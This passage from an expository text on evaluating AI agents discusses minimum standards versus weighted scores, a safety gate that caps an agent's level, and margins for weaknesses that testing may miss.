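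Minimum standards prevent a good result on one claim from making up for a terrible one on another. A minimum of 60 on every claim would reject the first agent and accept the second. *AgentStripes* uses a similar rule: a separate safety gate limits the level an agent can reach, however high its score. No confirmatory study has yet tested the scheme's predictions, one of which is that agents held back by the gate have deficiencies their scores do not reveal.

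The weakness of minimum standards is that a minimum of 60, for example, treats scores of 59 and 61 as completely different, and 61 and 100 as the same. Because of the trade-off between robust cooperation and exploitability, strict standards on both could also exclude every available agent. A disposition that can be too strong or too weak, such as a readiness to punish, probably needs both an upper and a lower limit.

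Reporting each result separately avoids these problems but leaves the decision to the reader. An evaluator can combine the methods by publishing every result with the partners and search that produced it, using minimum standards to decide which agents are fit for a particular use, and applying weights only to choose among those that pass. The standards should leave a margin for weakness the search missed. If a search usually finds about 70% of an agent's weakness, an agent with a measured shortfall of 0.7 may have a true shortfall of 1.
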